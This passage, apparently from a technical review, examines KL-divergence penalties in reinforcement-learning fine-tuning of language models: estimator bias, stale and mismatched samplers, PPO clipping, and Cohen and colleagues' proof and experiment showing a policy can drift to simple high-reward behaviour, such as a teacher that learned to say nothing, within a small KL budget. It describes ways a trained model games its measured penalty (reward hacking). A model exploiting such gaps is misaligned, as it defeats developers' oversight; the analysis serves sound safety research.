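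The two directions of KL differ most for answers that the reference almost never gives. The reverse-KL optimum, which is the intended one, multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β). Tang and Munos give the forward-KL optimum as β × reference(y) / (C − reward(y)), where C is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the reference gave B only once in a million times, the reverse-KL optimum would give it about seven times in a million, and the forward-KL optimum would give it half the time. This is because the forward KL mainly penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to the reference's usual answers, and a policy that still gives A half the time gets a penalty of only about 0.7 nats. Training could reach this optimum only if the policy happened to produce B often enough to learn from it, but strange text that earns a high reward is the kind of output that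 developers want the penalty to suppress.

The wrong direction can also keep the policy too close to the reference. With the 50/50 reference from the earlier two-answer example, k3 in the loss would stop the policy at 81% instead of the intended 88%.

### Single tokens and whole responses

The KL of a language model's whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. An early token affects this sum both through its own KL and through the text that follows it.

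Suppose a response has two tokens, and the policy and the reference each choose X or Y first with equal probability. After X, their distributions for the second token are identical. After Y, the KL between them is 2 nats, so the KL of the whole response is 1 nat. If the policy chose X 60% of the time, the total would fall to 0.82 nats (0.02 from the first token and 0.80 from the second). A gradient computed one token at a time does not include this incentive, because the KL of the first token alone is already zero. The correct sequence-level gradient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response, whereas the token-level gradient uses only the token's own log-ratio.

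An implementation can therefore use the correct gradient at each token and still have the wrong gradient for the whole response. Tang and Munos add that a per-token k3 loss term does not give the gradient of the sequence-level forward KL either, because that divergence requires text sampled from the reference model, and here the text is sampled from the policy.

Zhang and Ba argue that the token-level version is nevertheless better for long reasoning. The sequence-level gradient penalizes each token for all the drift that comes after it, and a chain of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. They find that penalizing tokens for later drift does not help when the reward is reliable. With their full method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. The method also replaced the fixed reference with a moving average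 of the policy and used a more exact KL estimator, so the gain cannot be attributed to token-level KL alone.

### Tests of the different choices

Tang and Munos first used policies with only 100 possible answers, for which they could compute the exact gradient. When the only goal was to return the policy to the reference, k1 in the loss made the KL grow, probably because its noise moved the parameters at random. k3 in the loss reduced the KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. With a reward added, k3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one, even with more samples.

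The difference nearly disappeared when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient achieved about the same reward for the same amount of KL. They suspect that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were almost equal. In the two-answer example, the two directions are also almost equal close to the reference. At q = 0.12, the reverse KL is 0.0021 and the forward KL is 0.0020. At q = 0.59, farther from the reference, they are 0.71 and 0.52.

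To test a larger distance between models, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while using k3 in the loss barely reduced it. Sequence-level gradients reduced it even faster than the token-level gradient. These results support their explanation, but the experiment doesn't directly test a safeguard because imitation has no reward pulling the policy away from the larger model.

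Liu and colleagues used a much heavier penalty (β = 0.5) on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They drew every response from the current policy, so stale samples could not cause errors. Runs with k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from runs with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. Both k2 and k3 in the loss restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference, with less variation in reward and response length.

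They attribute the difference to the factor that multiplies ∇log policy(y). With the correct gradient this factor is log(policy/reference), and with k3 in the loss it is 1 − reference/policy. The two factors are nearly equal when the policy and the reference give a response similar probabilities. If the policy makes a response 100 times as probable as the reference does, the factors are 4.6 and 0.99, so k3 in the loss holds the policy back much less. If the policy makes it 100 times less probable, they are −4.6 and −99, so k3 in the loss causes very large updates on the rare occasions when the policy produces such a response.

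The broadest comparison comes from Shah and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and found a different pattern for each combination of formula and place:

- **k1 in the reward**, the only one of the four with an unbiased gradient, trained stably.
- **k1 in the loss** was unstable in several runs. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at 1 and stable at 0.05, and the article's text and a figure caption disagree about 0.1.
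- **k3 in the reward** led to partial or complete collapse at every β.
- **k3 in the loss** trained stably, despite its biased gradient.

The results for k1 in the loss are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues. A term that averages zero does not push the policy in any direction on average, but it adds noise in proportion to β, and whether that noise ruins a run can depend on the model and on chance. Chance would also explain why Llama failed at β = 0.05 but not at β = 0.1.

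Of the two stable choices, k1 in the reward produced better models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative gain was 6.21% on two mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gain was 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% outside it. Because these gains are relative, 19% on a score of 40% would be less than 8 percentage points. Only Qwen gained more outside the training domain than in it, which weakens the claim that a correct gradient particularly improves generalization.

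The comparison also held β fixed, not the amount of drift. The same β restrains a policy by different amounts under the two directions of KL, and Shah and colleagues found that a lower β improved both methods, so part of the gain could come from a difference in how strongly the penalty acted. Tang and Munos compared their methods at equal KL and saw almost no difference. Shah and colleagues also examined the forward KL and the entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. The forward KL was lower with k3 in the loss, as the theory predicts, but neither measure explained the difference in performance.

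A smaller experiment that used the same estimate in both the reward and the loss gives better evidence for the role of the gradient. With β = 0.1 and 150 training steps, Qwen did better with k3 in both places than with k3 in the loss alone. Two other setups with unbiased gradients, k1 in the reward alone and k1 in both places, also beat k3 in the loss alone. Both k3 setups used the same formula, so the estimate's value cannot explain why adding k3 to the reward helped, although the effective strength of the penalty could still have differed.

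### When the responses come from an older policy

The derivations so far assume on-policy training. But developers often train off-policy, because they update the model several times on one large batch of responses, or generate and train in parallel to save time.

Differentiating the estimates on stored answers can even reverse the sign of the gradient. In the earlier example, the reference is 50/50, the policy now gives answer A 90% of the time, and the stored answers date from when the policy was also 50/50. The true KL rises at a rate of 2.2 as the probability of A increases, but the stored answers give gradients of −4.4 for k1, 8.4 for k2 and 20.2 for k3. The k1 penalty therefore pushes the policy further from the reference, while the k3 penalty pulls it back about nine times too strongly. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that k2's gradient is also biased on old responses, though generally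 less than the other two.

The standard correction is an importance weight, w = policy(y) / old policy(y), which gives a response more weight if the current policy is more likely to produce it than the old one was. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO's KL term lacks this weight. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, adopted the correction for large-scale training by multiplying k3 by w at each token before differentiating.

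The weight solves two problems together. It makes the average over old responses equal to the average over new ones, and because w contains the current policy, differentiating it supplies the term that k3 in the loss omits. The gradient of w × k3 is

w × (k3 + 1 − r) × ∇log policy(y) = w × log(policy/reference) × ∇log policy(y)

which has the factor for the reverse KL. Multiplying k3 by w therefore corrects the direction of the KL even if the old and current policies are the same.

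DeepSeek-AI was mainly concerned about tokens that the current policy makes much less probable than the reference does. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 10%, the old policy gave it 1%, and the current policy gives it 0.1%. Without the weight, the factor is 1 − 100 = −99, which pushes very strongly to make the token more probable. With the weight, it is 0.1 × log(0.01), or about −0.46. If the current probability falls to 0.01%, the unweighted factor becomes −999 and the weighted one about −0.07. According to DeepSeek-AI, the unbounded factors cause noisy updates that accumulate, lower the quality of later samples and destabilize training. It introduced the correction together with several other stabilizing measures, including a mask that keeps the choice of tokens consistent between sampling and training, so we can't tell from its account how much the KL correction helped.

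The corrected estimate is unbiased for each token, given the text that precedes it. It is still biased for the whole response, because the old policy generated that preceding text and because the gradient leaves out each token's effect on later ones. A full correction would multiply the weights of all the tokens in the response. If the current policy made each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probable than the old policy did, the combined weight would be about 21,000. If it made each 1% less probable, the weight would be about 0.00004. A few responses would then dominate the average, so Shah and colleagues consider the full correction too noisy for long responses.

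They therefore tested the uncorrected methods on old responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with β = 0.005 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using responses that lagged up to 20 steps behind the policy. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with either k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although neither has an unbiased gradient in this setting.

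### Does the error matter in practice?

k3 in the loss trained stably in all of Shah and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, and GRPO has produced strong reasoning models with it. One reason is that both directions of KL are lowest when the policy equals the reference, so k3 in the loss still pulls the policy back, if not always with the right force. Tang and Munos call it a bug, and Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of KL as a design choice. A developer who deliberately chose the forward KL would have no gradient error at the token level, but would have to accept the larger shift toward rare, highly rewarded answers.

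A second reason is that the penalty contributes little on these tasks. DeepSeek-AI found that a weak KL penalty, or none, can improve performance in mathematics. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run with no KL penalty did best. Zhang and colleagues compared their corrected method with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the KL penalty. The best scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, were 40.6% for GRPO, 47.4% for DAPO and 52.1% for their method. However, their method also limits extreme importance weights, regularly updates the reference and borrows several techniques from DAPO, so we cannot attribute its lead over either method to the KL gradient.

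Liu and colleagues note one case in which the penalty seems to have mattered for mathematics and similar tasks. ProRL, a method for unusually long training, kept k2 in the loss and periodically reset the reference so that the penalty would not hold the model back. Its developers credited the penalty with preventing overfitting.

All of these comparisons use tasks whose answers a program or string match can check. Drift is less dangerous there, because a policy cannot raise its score much without solving the problems. A developer could almost do without the KL penalty on such tasks, and the wrong gradient often reduces accuracy only slightly. The penalty matters more when the reward is a learned model with its own errors, where it may be the main defense against reward hacking. None of these experiments compares the gradients in that setting, so they do not show that the wrong one is harmless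 there.

### Wrong targets, noise and exploitation

Most of these failures are not exploitation, because they lack a positive estimation gap that grows during training. When responses are sampled from the current policy, k1 and k3 are correct on average for any policy, so the optimizer gains nothing from estimation errors. When training collapsed with k3 in the reward, the models became less accurate, even though accuracy was the main part of their training objective.

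k3 in the loss is harder to classify, because in effect it replaces the reverse KL with the forward KL. If the forward KL counts as the estimate, the gap in the example with the 90/10 reference is 0.11 nats at the intended optimum and 0.19 where training actually stops, and moving between them improves the objective that training follows. That would meet all three conditions for exploitation. With the 50/50 reference, however, the forward KL is larger than the reverse KL, so the gap is negative and training stops too early. Wrong target is the better description, since the error depends on the shape of the reference and can either loosen or tighten the penalty.

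The clearest candidate for exploitation is k1 when it is used in the loss on old responses without importance weights. Training can then reduce the estimate by making those responses less probable. In the example with 50/50 stored answers, raising the policy's probability of A from 90% to 99% lowers the estimate from −0.51 to −1.61, while the true KL rises from 0.37 to 0.64. The estimate's error grows from 0.88 to 2.25, which improves the training objective. The estimate has no lower limit, although the true KL in this example cannot exceed 0.69.

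Sampling a new batch of responses closes the gap again, so the damage depends on how long training reuses the old ones. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the loss became more unstable when they updated the model several times on each batch. This mechanism could explain the extra instability, but so could larger random noise. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the true KL on fresh responses during the run.

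## Can a language model lower its measured KL without staying close to the reference model?

Even when responses are not stale, generation settings and differences between software systems can break the rule that KL samples must come from the policy itself. If "sampler" means the distribution that actually produces the text, the average log-ratio (k1) over that text is

average of log [policy(y) / reference(y)] = KL(sampler ‖ reference) − KL(sampler ‖ policy)

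When the sampler and the policy are identical, the last term is zero and the average is the true KL. When they differ, the policy can lower the measured KL by giving less probability to text that the sampler often produces. The measured KL can then fall below zero, so subtracting it as a penalty increases the reward.

### A penalty that turns into a reward

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes this problem in TRL, the company's library for training language models with reinforcement learning. One cause is a minimum response length. Until a response reaches that length, the software blocks the token that would end it and samples from the other tokens. But the KL calculation still uses the policy's original probabilities, as if the end token had been available.

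Suppose the reference gives the end token a probability of 0.5 at every position, and the policy raises it to 0.9. The other tokens now share 0.1 instead of 0.5. If they shrink in proportion, each forced token contributes ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 to the measured KL. Twenty forced tokens give a measured KL of −32 nats, which adds 3.2 to the reward at β = 0.1. The true KL at each of these positions is +0.37 nats. Raising the end token's probability to 0.99 increases the bonus to 7.8, and raising it to 0.999 increases the bonus to 12.4, while the true KL never exceeds 0.7 nats per position. The forced text doesn't change, because the software removes the end token before it samples.

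Two versions of Hugging Face's explanation give opposite directions for the probability shift. In the FAQ, the policy gives the end token a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones. A forum question, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes a version in which the end token gets a very high probability and the rest get very low ones. The forum version is correct. If the policy lowered the end token's probability to 0.1, each forced token would score ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59, and twenty of them would reduce the reward by 1.2.

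The forum version also mentions padding, the filler tokens that software adds to short responses so that all responses in a batch have the same length. If the KL calculation includes these tokens, the policy can lower the measured KL by making them improbable.

Top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens, can also lower the measured KL while the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose the reference gives two common words probabilities of 0.45 each and spreads the remaining 0.10 over a thousand rare ones. The policy changes these to 0.20 for each common word and 0.60 for the rare words combined. With k = 2, the software still produces only the two common words, so the measured KL is ln(0.20/0.45) = −0.81, while the policy's true KL from the reference is +0.75.

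These examples have all three marks of exploitation if the optimizer follows the objective. Whether it does depends on where the developer puts the penalty. With k1 in the loss, each update makes the sampled tokens less probable. This effect normally averages out because the end token is sometimes sampled. If the software blocks the end token, it is never sampled, so its probability is never pushed down and keeps rising.

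With k1 in the reward, as in the TRL setup, the direct effect is the opposite. The forced tokens receive the bonus, so the algorithm makes them more probable, which lowers the end token's probability again. The model can still exploit the bonus indirectly, because an early word gets credit for bonuses on later tokens. If forced tokens score −1.61 after one opening word and zero after another, the first word receives 3.2 more reward over twenty tokens and becomes more common. Hugging Face warns that a model can often exploit such a bug more easily than it can learn the real task, but gives no measurements.

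Using k3 in the loss removes the bonus, since k3 cannot be negative. In the minimum-length example, k3 is 2.39, which is far too high, and its gradient pushes the end token's probability back toward 0.5. In the top-k example, k3 is 0.44, which is too low but still a penalty.

The FAQ recommends sampling from the full distribution, with no minimum length, top-k off, and top-p at 1.0. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. A single batch can give a negative KL estimate by chance, as the one-answer estimates earlier showed, but an average that stays negative points to a fault.

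The forum post *Unstable PPO training* describes a failed run in which the user trained a model to answer questions from a supplied text, with a separate answer-scoring model as the reward. TRL warned of a KL of −5,529.82, which would have added 553 to the reward at β = 0.1. The average ratio between new and old probabilities reached about 2.4 quadrillion, against a warning threshold of 10, and the run then produced invalid numbers and stopped. Nobody established the cause. The user set a minimum length only as an attempted fix, and a ratio that large suggests a numerical breakdown, so the run is weak evidence of exploitation.

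### Truncated sampling without a KL penalty

Truncated sampling can damage training even without a KL penalty. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with no KL term. The sampling software kept only the 20 most probable tokens and then applied top-p at 0.95, while the trainer used the full distribution.

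When an update makes a sampled token less probable, some of the freed probability goes to rare tokens outside the allowed set. The software never samples these, so no later update corrects them directly. Updates that make sampled tokens more probable have the opposite effect. The two effects would roughly cancel if they were equally strong. But when the researchers counted unfinished responses as failures, the downward updates dominated, because long responses failed more often and contained more tokens. The policy became flatter, which moved more probability outside the allowed set and made the effect of the next downward update stronger.

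Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25 and to zero by step 50. When the trainer applied the same truncation as the sampler, accuracy was 69.2% at step 100. Importance weights left 98% of the effect in place, because the correct weight for each sampled token was the total probability of the allowed set, about 0.99, and reweighting cannot restore tokens that are never sampled.

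The policy lost accuracy and gained nothing, so this is not exploitation. However, the same flattening lowers measured KL in the top-k example, so with a k1 penalty the policy would have appeared to move closer to the reference as it collapsed. The runs had no KL penalty, so they do not show whether the resulting bonus would have sped up the collapse.

Wang and colleagues also surveyed training software and published recipes. Of the 55 that disclosed their sampling settings, seven trained with an uncorrected mismatch. TRL's developers added a correction for one of its trainers in October 2026.

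DeepSeek-AI corrects the problem with Keep Sampling Mask. The system records which tokens top-k or top-p allowed at each position, and the trainer sets the policy's probability for all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. In the top-k example, the two common words return to 0.5 each, no matter how flat the underlying policy is. Each word's log ratio to the full reference is then ln(0.50/0.45) = +0.11, which removes the bonus.

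The penalty now applies only to the truncated policy, though. The underlying policy still has a KL of 0.75, which would matter if someone later used the model without truncation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps truncation because it prevents the model from training on extremely improbable tokens, and reports that top-p with the mask kept the model's language consistent. *Stale but Stable* (2026) turns truncation off instead, which is simpler.

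### Two engines with the same weights

Even with truncation off, the sampler and the policy usually differ slightly. Developers generate responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate training software. The two programs load the same weights but round and add numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

The effect on measured KL is usually small. *Stale but Stable* reports a KL between trainer and sampler of about 0.001. If that is a per-token figure, the error over a 1,000-token response would be about 1 nat, or 0.1 reward at β = 0.1. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that the effect on the main reward gradient can be much larger. The paper introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly,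 and compares it with vLLM.

They first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with one update per batch, so the responses were never stale. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with vLLM, but rose to 0.753 with VeXact. Only the engine differed, so small numerical differences were enough to cause the drop.

A second experiment used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. vLLM generated the responses, and the trainer recomputed their probabilities. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the k1 and k3 estimates of the KL between the updated policy and the previous one stayed almost flat. Both policies' probabilities came from the trainer, so the estimates could not reflect the difference between the trainer's probabilities and vLLM's.

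When the trainer instead used the probabilities that vLLM reported, the KL estimates rose, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The researchers say that the optimizer "exploits numerical artifacts" in the trainer. As evidence, they report that in the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one implied by the reward, compared with none when using VeXact. This shows that updates were misdirected, but the researchers did not test whether the optimizer gained from the mismatch.

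Engine differences are worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects and produce a very different probability. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that differences in an ordinary model were small and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were extremely large, and a major reason was that the engines selected different experts.

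These rare cases make an exact correction impractical, because a few enormous importance weights dominate the gradient even when each weight covers only one token. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that the exact correction's variance bound was more than 20 times as large as the bound with no correction. They therefore cap the weights, more tightly for tokens the model is confident about, and accept some bias.

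DeepSeek-AI's Keep Routing instead avoids the disagreement by recording which experts handled each token during generation and making the trainer use the same ones. DeepSeek-AI calls this crucial for stable training and has used it since DeepSeek-V3-0324, a March 2025 model, but does not report its effect separately.

### Stale samples and feedback

Staleness differs from engine mismatch because training itself creates it. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by computing a third probability for each token, using the trainer's software with the sampler's older weights:

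log(policy now / sampler) = log(policy now / old policy) + log(old policy / sampler)

The first term on the right is the lag from stale weights, and the second is the engine's numerical error. In the 40-step runs, the numerical error stayed roughly constant, but the lag compounded because each biased update moved the policy further from the sampler, which increased the bias in the next update.

They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown puzzles, using either a low-precision 8-bit sampler or one that kept its initial weights throughout training. The table shows each model's final KL from models trained on-policy, divided by the KL between two separate on-policy runs. On-policy training reached 46.5% accuracy.

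| Correction | 8-bit sampler: KL | Accuracy | Stale sampler: KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Capped importance weights | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |

Score centering subtracts the average push that the sampler's tokens would give the policy regardless of reward. It works well when the error is nearly constant, but not when the error grows. Li and colleagues also combined corrections for the two sources and updated the sampler's weights when the lag became too large. In a larger model, those updates prevented collapses that had not shown up in a KL measured on the sampler's text. Such a KL compares the models only in contexts the old policy would have produced, so it can stay low while the current policy behaves very differently in the contexts it produces itself.

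Engine error may grow in longer runs. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw the mismatch rise sharply around step 300 in a 4-billion-parameter model, just as accuracy collapsed. A learning rate ten times lower kept the mismatch small, so the mismatch depended on how training changed the weights. Most forms of importance weighting only delayed the collapse. Because performance fell as the mismatch grew, the result fits instability better than exploitation, although a growing mismatch is one sign of exploitation.

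DeepSeek-AI limits the damage with off-policy sequence masking. For each response, the system averages log(sampler/policy) over the tokens, using the probabilities that the inference engine reported, so the result includes both staleness and engine error. If this average exceeds a threshold and the response scored below its group's average, the trainer drops the response from the reward part of the objective but still applies the KL penalty to it. Responses with above-average scores always stay, because DeepSeek-AI considers stale bad examples more harmful than stale good ones.

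This average is itself a KL estimate from a single response. If the policy now gives every token 20% less probability than the sampler did, the average is 0.22. If it doubles the probability of half the tokens and halves the probability of the rest, the average is zero and the mask keeps the response, even though every token's probability changed by a factor of two. The training library Swift leaves this mask off by default, according to its *Training-Inference-Mismatch* page. If the inference engine's probabilities are unavailable, Swift uses older ones instead, and if the trainer computed those, the mask no longer detects engine error.

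Another approach is to reduce a response's influence gradually as the policy moves away from the sampler. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with batches split into eight successive updates. In a mixture-of-experts model, average mathematics accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 57.0% for GRPO. In a small ordinary model the gap was much smaller, 28.3% compared with 26.8%. The figures for both methods are probably somewhat high, because each comes from the checkpoint with the best average accuracy.

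### PPO's clip as a one-sample limit

PPO and GRPO have a second safeguard, clipping, which relies on sampled tokens and is meant to keep each round of updates small. For each sampled token y, they compute the ratio ρ = policy(y) / old policy(y). Once ρ leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to move it further out.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the clip limits an estimate of the policy change rather than the change itself. A standard measure of the change is total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others, which equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens from the old policy. The clip uses |ρ − 1| for one token at a time, so it relies on a single-sample estimate of that average.

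Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which can be large even when little probability moves. If a rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping applies, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. Now suppose a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and one other token rises from 0.01 to 0.20. This moves 19% of the probability, but the common token's ratio is 0.81, which is within the limit. The old policy samples the common token 99% of the time, so the ratio is within the limit in 99% of checks. In the other 1%, it is 20. Averaging half the ratio's distance from 1 over these samples gives the correct total variation, 0.19, but a single check does not reliably measure it.

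Engine error adds noise, mostly for rare tokens. According to Yu and colleagues' formula, if the engines' odds for a token differ by a factor of 1.5, the ratio between their probabilities can be about 1.5 for a token with a probability of 0.01, but only 1.005 for one with a probability of 0.99. If the trainer uses the inference engine's probabilities in ρ, clipping can therefore apply to a rare token before the policy has changed.

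Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with a limit on estimated divergence. Their simplest version compares the token's old and new probabilities, which gives 0.0099 for the rare token above and 0.19 for the common one. In their tests, training was more stable and efficient than with GRPO, even without a method like Keep Routing. This estimate can also be too low, because it treats all other tokens as one group. If the sampled token keeps its probability while two others swap probabilities, the estimate is zero.

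A misleading ratio differs from a negative KL estimate because clipping does not reward the policy for a low estimate. Noise in the ratio blocks some harmless updates and allows some large ones, but none of these experiments shows a policy learning to make the ratio misleading. Even when clipping works perfectly, it does not keep the policy near the reference model, because it compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch, and many small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

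## What happens when the reference model is only an approximation of the behavior one trusts?

A developer can calculate KL divergence exactly but measure it from the wrong model. The reference policy is usually a language model trained to predict human text, so it only approximates the behavior the developer trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies how an optimizer can exploit the difference between the reference policy and the trusted behavior. In that paper, "trusted" means only that the people being imitated would avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.

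The developer wants to limit KL(policy ‖ trusted), but training uses KL(policy ‖ reference). Subtracting one from the other gives the estimation gap:

gap = E[log (reference(y) / trusted(y))]

KL divergence is averaged over the policy's outputs, so the policy's divergence from the reference is much smaller than its divergence from the trusted behavior when it favors outputs to which the reference gives too much probability. Suppose trusted people would take a harmful shortcut once in a million times, but the reference gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that takes the shortcut 10% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the reference and 1.06 nats from the trusted behavior. For a policy that always takes it, the divergences are 6.9 and 13.8 nats. If the shortcut earns enough reward, this case has all three marks of exploitation, even though every KL calculation is correct.

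### Two small divergences and an infinite third

The policy and the trusted behavior can each have a small KL divergence from the reference model while the policy's KL divergence from the trusted behavior is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a single yes-or-no action. Suppose the trusted person never takes the action, while the reference and the policy both take it 1% of the time. Then KL(policy ‖ reference) is zero and KL(trusted ‖ reference) is about 0.01 nats, but KL(policy ‖ trusted) is infinite because it contains the term 0.01 × log(0.01/0). Replacing 1% with a smaller positive number can bring KL(trusted ‖ reference) as close to zero as one likes, but KL(policy ‖ trusted) remains infinite.

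Ordinary training on human text reduces KL(trusted ‖ reference), which averages over what people write. It therefore hardly penalizes a model for giving a little probability to text people never write. Samples from the model rarely include such text, but an optimizer will make it common if it earns a high reward.

### How an imitator leaves room for simple behavior

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction from the 1960s. The imitator considers every computer program that could predict the next action. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), so every extra bit of code halves the weight. Programs that predict the data well then gain weight, and the imitator's own prediction is the weighted average. The proof has five steps:

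1. Choose an event that has never happened in the agent's history and that takes little code to describe. One of their examples is reaching a point where the next action will probably send an email to the White House.
2. Take any program that predicts human actions and write a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then switches to a policy with near-maximal utility. The extra code, which describes the event, the utility function and the search for such a policy, has a length of Δ bits.
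3. The copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change this ratio.
4. The same is true of every program, so the modified copies together always hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. Once the event happens, all the copies predict the near-optimal policy. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it. The log-ratio between them can never exceed Δ × ln 2, and neither can the KL.

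(The printed theorem has Δ / ln 2, which is about twice as large and also true.)

The limit covers the policy's entire future. If Δ were 30 bits, the switch would use at most 21 nats of the policy's KL allowance, whether the policy then acted for a hundred steps or a million. The policy can also copy the imitator until the event happens, which uses none of the allowance.

More training data helps very little. As data accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, which makes Δ larger, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a particular time step is a new event, and some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, are easy to describe. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite huge datasets.

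The theorem assumes nothing about the people being imitated, who may be perfectly safe. It does assume an imitator that no computer can run exactly, and it shows only that a near-optimal policy exists within the KL limit, not that training would find it. The danger depends on a separate premise, that near-maximal reward requires harmful behavior, such as taking control of the reward away from people. The KL limit could also be large in practice. If the extra code took 100 bytes, the limit would be about 550 nats, far above those in the experiment below. The theorem is therefore more informative about how the KL limit grows than about how large it is.

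Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. A limit of 0.01 on total variation would let a policy take an action 1% of the time even if the reference never takes it. A finite KL divergence rules this out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected utility, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

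### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The base model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a policy built on the same model wrote the teacher's side. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and this score was the policy's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The base model was also the reference, so the researchers could calculate the KL at each token exactly by summing over all 32,000 possible next tokens.

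A fixed KL penalty failed because it was either too small to offset the reward from a high-reward strategy or so large that the policy never improved. The researchers instead built a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode into the policy itself, and raised it gradually from zero during the first half of training. They did three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

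With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty messages are short, so many fit into an episode, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing or for reliably producing empty replies, but the teacher still used almost all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

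Most of the penalty came from the first few replies. After several empty messages, the base model predicts more of them, so the policy can keep sending them while differing little from the base model. For example, suppose the base model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the first empty message, 1 in 10 to the second, and 95% to each later one. The first message adds 6.9 nats to the penalty, the second adds 2.3, and the next twenty add only 1.0 in total.

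The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows which teacher won and how often.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat policy and 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

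The results support the claim that an optimizer can move an imitator onto a simple behavior for only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not test whether near-optimal policies are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The experiment also cannot show how much of the failure came from the imitation, because the reward was badly flawed and no run used a known trusted policy as the reference.

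### Total and per-token budgets

Cohen and colleagues also trained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the lower per-token KL would suggest that the teacher behaved more like the base model. The extra tokens came after the switch to silence, when staying silent added almost no KL.

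They therefore advise developers to think about total KL. A limit of 0.02 nats per token allows about 5 nats over 256 tokens but 200 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is enough for many such switches. Zhang and Ba prefer token-level penalties for long reasoning, which is consistent with this advice because they are considering tasks with reliable rewards, where later drift does little harm.

### How far was the teacher from real conversations?

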